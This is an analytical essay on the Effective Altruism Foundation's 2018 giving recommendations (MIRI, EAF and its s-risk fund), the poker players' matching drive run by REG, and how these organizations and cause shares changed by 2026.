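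The result also depends heavily on what a donation can achieve. If the same money changes either probability by the same number of percentage points, the factor of 100 no longer matters, and any weight above 1 favors the donation against the bad future. If s-risk work can remove ten times as large a fraction of its risk per dollar, the first threshold falls from 100 to 10. That could happen if almost nobody is doing the work yet. In *Our plans for 2019*, EAF's co-executive directors, Torges and Vollmer (2018), considered neglect a stronger reason to support EAF than unusual pessimism about the future. Their preference makes sense on these numbers, since a donor persuaded by neglect needs a much less extreme view about suffering.

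A weight of 100 is extreme, because it means one day of suffering outweighs 99 days of equally intense happiness, while most people accept some pain for much smaller pleasures. A defender could reply that everyday pain is a bad guide to torture, and that many people would refuse a day of torture even for 100 wonderful days. But there is no agreed way to tell when a pain and a pleasure are equally intense, so part of the disagreement may be about how to compare them. EAF acknowledged that many people reject giving priority to suffering, and cited the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Neil Sinhababu as examples.

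### The case for MIRI, then and now

One of EAF's two reasons for choosing MIRI over other AI safety organizations was MIRI's research on agent foundations, which is mathematical work on how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. EAF thought this approach was the most likely to produce safeguards against the very worst outcomes. It didn't explain the connection in its recommendations, but it worried about conflicts between AI systems, and whether two systems cooperate or fight may depend on the theory of decision-making they follow.

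EAF also believed that MIRI had considerably more room for funding than other organizations in the field. MIRI's fundraiser that winter gives this some support. MIRI (2018) set a lower target of $500,000, the gap between what it had raised so far that year and its expected spending in the next, and an upper target of $1.2 million to keep up with faster growth. According to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019), 348 donors gave $951,817. By its own projections, MIRI could therefore have used about $250,000 more, but this doesn't show whether it had more room for funding than other organizations.

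The first reason no longer describes MIRI. Technical research was its main focus until about 2022, according to MIRI (2025). Since then it has concentrated on warning the public and policymakers about superintelligent AI. In 2025 it promoted a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and published a draft international agreement to halt the race to build such systems. It still supported "a small amount" of in-house technical alignment research. The $2.3 million marked "research" in its projected $8 million budget for 2026 was largely for governance.

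An s-risk donor might still want to support MIRI, since an AI system that nobody builds can't cause astronomical suffering. But this new argument depends on whether a ban is achievable, which EAF's 2018 assessment of agent foundations can't settle. MIRI's funding situation has also changed. It received enough in 2020 and 2021 to go six years without a fundraiser, then set out at the end of 2025 to raise $6 million to give it two years of reserves.

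### EAF's recommendation of itself

EAF ranked itself first because it knew of no other organization devoted specifically to s-risks. It had struggled to identify anything that would reliably reduce these risks, so it thought research was the most urgent need. It expected most future insights to come from work it initiated.

That is a reasonable argument for funding s-risk research, but being the only group in the field doesn't show that EAF did the research well. A reader of the plans for 2019 asked what set EAF's research apart and what evidence there was that it had been useful, and the reply gave donors little basis for judging it. The Effective Altruism Foundation (2018) said the difference was its philosophical focus and, in practice, its attention to conflicts involving AI systems. As public evidence, it cited a well-received talk and several citations by the Global Priorities Institute,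 a research group at Oxford. It also reported criticism that its research was often too long and broad.

In 2019, the Open Philanthropy Project, a large US grantmaker, awarded EAF $1 million over two years. This was better evidence because the money came from outside, but the grant wasn't a judgment on the research alone. EAF had worked on its communication guidelines with Nick Beckstead while he was a program officer at Open Philanthropy, and EAF linked the grant to the interest it expected the guidelines to create.

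EAF's other advice makes simple self-interest a less convincing explanation. Torges and Vollmer told donors who were undecided between causes to give elsewhere that year, because EAF already had $1.4 million in reserves, enough for 18 months. It wanted $400,000 more. EAF also said that a matched donation to its fund was likely to do more good than a donation to EAF itself, so the top two places on the list switched for anyone who could still get a match from the players' drive.

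Donors could no longer earmark ordinary gifts to EAF for REG, so anyone who wanted to support REG's fundraising, as Dickens had in 2015, would mainly have funded s-risk research. REG cost EAF an estimated $68,505 in 2018, equal to about 7% of EAF's planned budget for 2019.

### The EAF Fund

The fund aimed to reduce the worst s-risks from advanced AI. Its main focus areas were decision theory, AI governance, AI designs that do relatively little harm if they fail, and research into what else might matter for the long-term future. Lukas Gloor, Brian Tomasik and Jonas Vollmer decided on grants by majority vote. Gloor and Vollmer worked for EAF, and Tomasik had helped found FRI and still advised it.

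The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) announced the fund with a balance of $68,638 and two grants already made. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, received $26,000, mainly for surveys of what people believe about the value of different populations. The surveys could show how many people share EAF's view of suffering. Daniel Kokotajlo, a doctoral student, received $27,450 so that he could stop teaching and work full-time on AI and decision theory.

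EAF promised never to use the fund for its own work. It then cited this promise as a reason to donate to EAF instead, since EAF could pass money to the fund but not the other way round. EAF did have this extra flexibility, but it is useful only to donors who trust EAF to judge its own projects against other people's. Donors worried about the conflict of interest would have wanted the restriction.

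The fund seems to have kept the promise, but it has often supported people close to the organization. FRI's successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), hired Kokotajlo in 2020, according to the EA Forum page *Does the Center on Long-Term Risk get funding from the Long-Term Future Fund?* CLR's current record of grants, *CLR Fund*, includes $3,000 and £3,200 for two people to work with CLR staff before becoming fellows there. It also includes $251,060 for research at the University of Michigan by Michael Wellman, an established academic outside the organization. In a field this small, a rule against funding anyone who might later join CLR would exclude many of the people the fund exists to support. But the fund's existing rule ensures less independence from CLR than donors might assume.

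EAF expected the fund to allocate between $400,000 and $1.5 million in its first year. In 2019 the fund made six grants totalling $221,306 and had another $600,000 unspent, partly because EAF couldn't hire someone to investigate grants. This supports EAF's view that money for specific projects was not the main shortage.

### What poker players saw in 2018

It is unclear whether REG's own page changed in 2018 to reflect its parent's priorities. The latest dated list connected with REG comes from the December 2018 matching drive, by then called the Double Up Drive, which REG again administered for Dan Smith and other players. That list looks very different from EAF's.

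The drive opened with $940,000 in matching funds for eight charities that MIRI described as focused on "near-term causes". They were the Malaria Consortium, GiveDirectly, Helen Keller International, GiveWell, ACE, the Good Food Institute, StrongMinds and the Massachusetts Bail Fund. The player Aaron Merchak backed another $200,000 in matching funds for MIRI and REG, two charities concerned with the long-term future. Tom Crowley then won a fantasy sports championship and gave half his winnings, and AMF and Effective Altruism Funds' Long-Term Future Fund joined the list.

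"REG" here almost certainly meant the EAF Fund, because EAF said it was still using the old name for the drive. Players who knew REG as a project that raised money for bed nets, among other things, could therefore have picked the familiar name and funded research on s-risks. The name would have been confusing even if the donation page explained it.

The selection probably reflects the players' priorities more than REG's. According to GFI's *Pro poker players are betting on good food*, the four donors behind the initial match put significant effort into choosing the charities. MIRI's supporters had $229,000 matched, about 8% of the total, down from 13% in the 2017 challenge.

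The Effective Altruism Foundation (2019) reported that REG and EAF's tax-deductible donation service together raised $9,968,506 over the whole year, of which 32% went to the long-term future. Torges and Vollmer had expected about 15% only weeks before the year ended, so a few large gifts in December may explain the difference. For REG alone, EAF put the share at about 34% of $5.16 million, or $1.75 million. Donations to MIRI in the drive, including matching funds, came to $458,000, so at least $1.3 million for the long-term future must have come from other gifts.

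The $5.16 million already includes EAF's counterfactual adjustment, which EAF now explained for the drive. It took full credit for the $2.72 million in matching funds, reasoning that the players had learned about effective altruism through REG, but credit for only about a fifth of what other donors gave. Counting a fifth of those donations is cautious, but counting all of the matching funds is generous, given Smith's role.

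### What became of REG and its parent

EAF estimated that REG's fundraising multiplier in 2018 was about 75, by far its highest. The multiplier mostly reflected relationships that REG had built in earlier years, and EAF was now spending much less time on REG, as planned. EAF had also concluded that s-risks were a poor cause for fundraising outside the effective altruism movement, and that its own advantage lay in research. By December 2019, EAF planned to maintain REG but not expand it.

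In March 2020, EAF stopped using its own name for most of its work and renamed FRI the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020) calls the FRI name "confusing and grandiose" for such a small group. The EAF name dated from when the foundation coordinated effective altruists in German-speaking countries, work it had given up in 2018.

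REG has no clear end date. The EA Forum's entry still described it in the present tense in January 2022, citing a team page from that year. By then the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had moved to an independent UK charity, according to CLR's *Transparency*. EAF's Swiss foundation entered formal liquidation on 16 December 2024, and EAF ceased operations in 2025. EAF's home page now asks visitors to support CLR, which was at the top of the 2018 list of recommendations.

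The fund also continued under CLR's name. It had made 46 grants by the end of March 2026, but only three since the start of 2025, totalling less than $10,000. Work on s-risks had other sources of funding too. In *Fundraiser 2020* (2020), CLR said it would advise a new foundation on grants, and that the foundation had about $45 million for this work.

The players' drive, Double Up Drive, continued without its former administrator. It was an independent US nonprofit by 2021, when it formed a partnership with The Life You Can Save (*You Donate. They Match. Announcing our new partnership with Double Up Drive!*, 2021). Double Up Drive reports $29.9 million in donations since 2014, including $1,153,848 for ten charities in its 2025 drive.

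### The mix of causes compared with 2026

In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Moore (2026) estimated where more than 70 organizations that raise or direct money for effective charities sent about $2 billion in 2025. Two of them, GiveWell and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), accounted for around 80% of the money, so the table also gives the shares without them. The 2018 column combines REG with EAF's donation service.

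| Cause | REG and donation service, 2018 | All organizations, 2025 | Without the two largest, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and development | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Long-term future or catastrophic risks | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| Animal welfare | 23% | 10% | 10% |
| Climate, other and unknown | 6% | 10% | 30% |

EAF's donors gave animal charities more than twice the share in 2018 that the field as a whole gave them in 2025. The long-term share was about the same as for all organizations but considerably higher than in the last column, which is the better comparison for a small fundraiser. The categories don't match exactly, because catastrophic risks include pandemics, which a donor might care about purely for the sake of people alive today. Moore also called the 2025 figures rough, and a few large donors could have shifted the percentages in either year.
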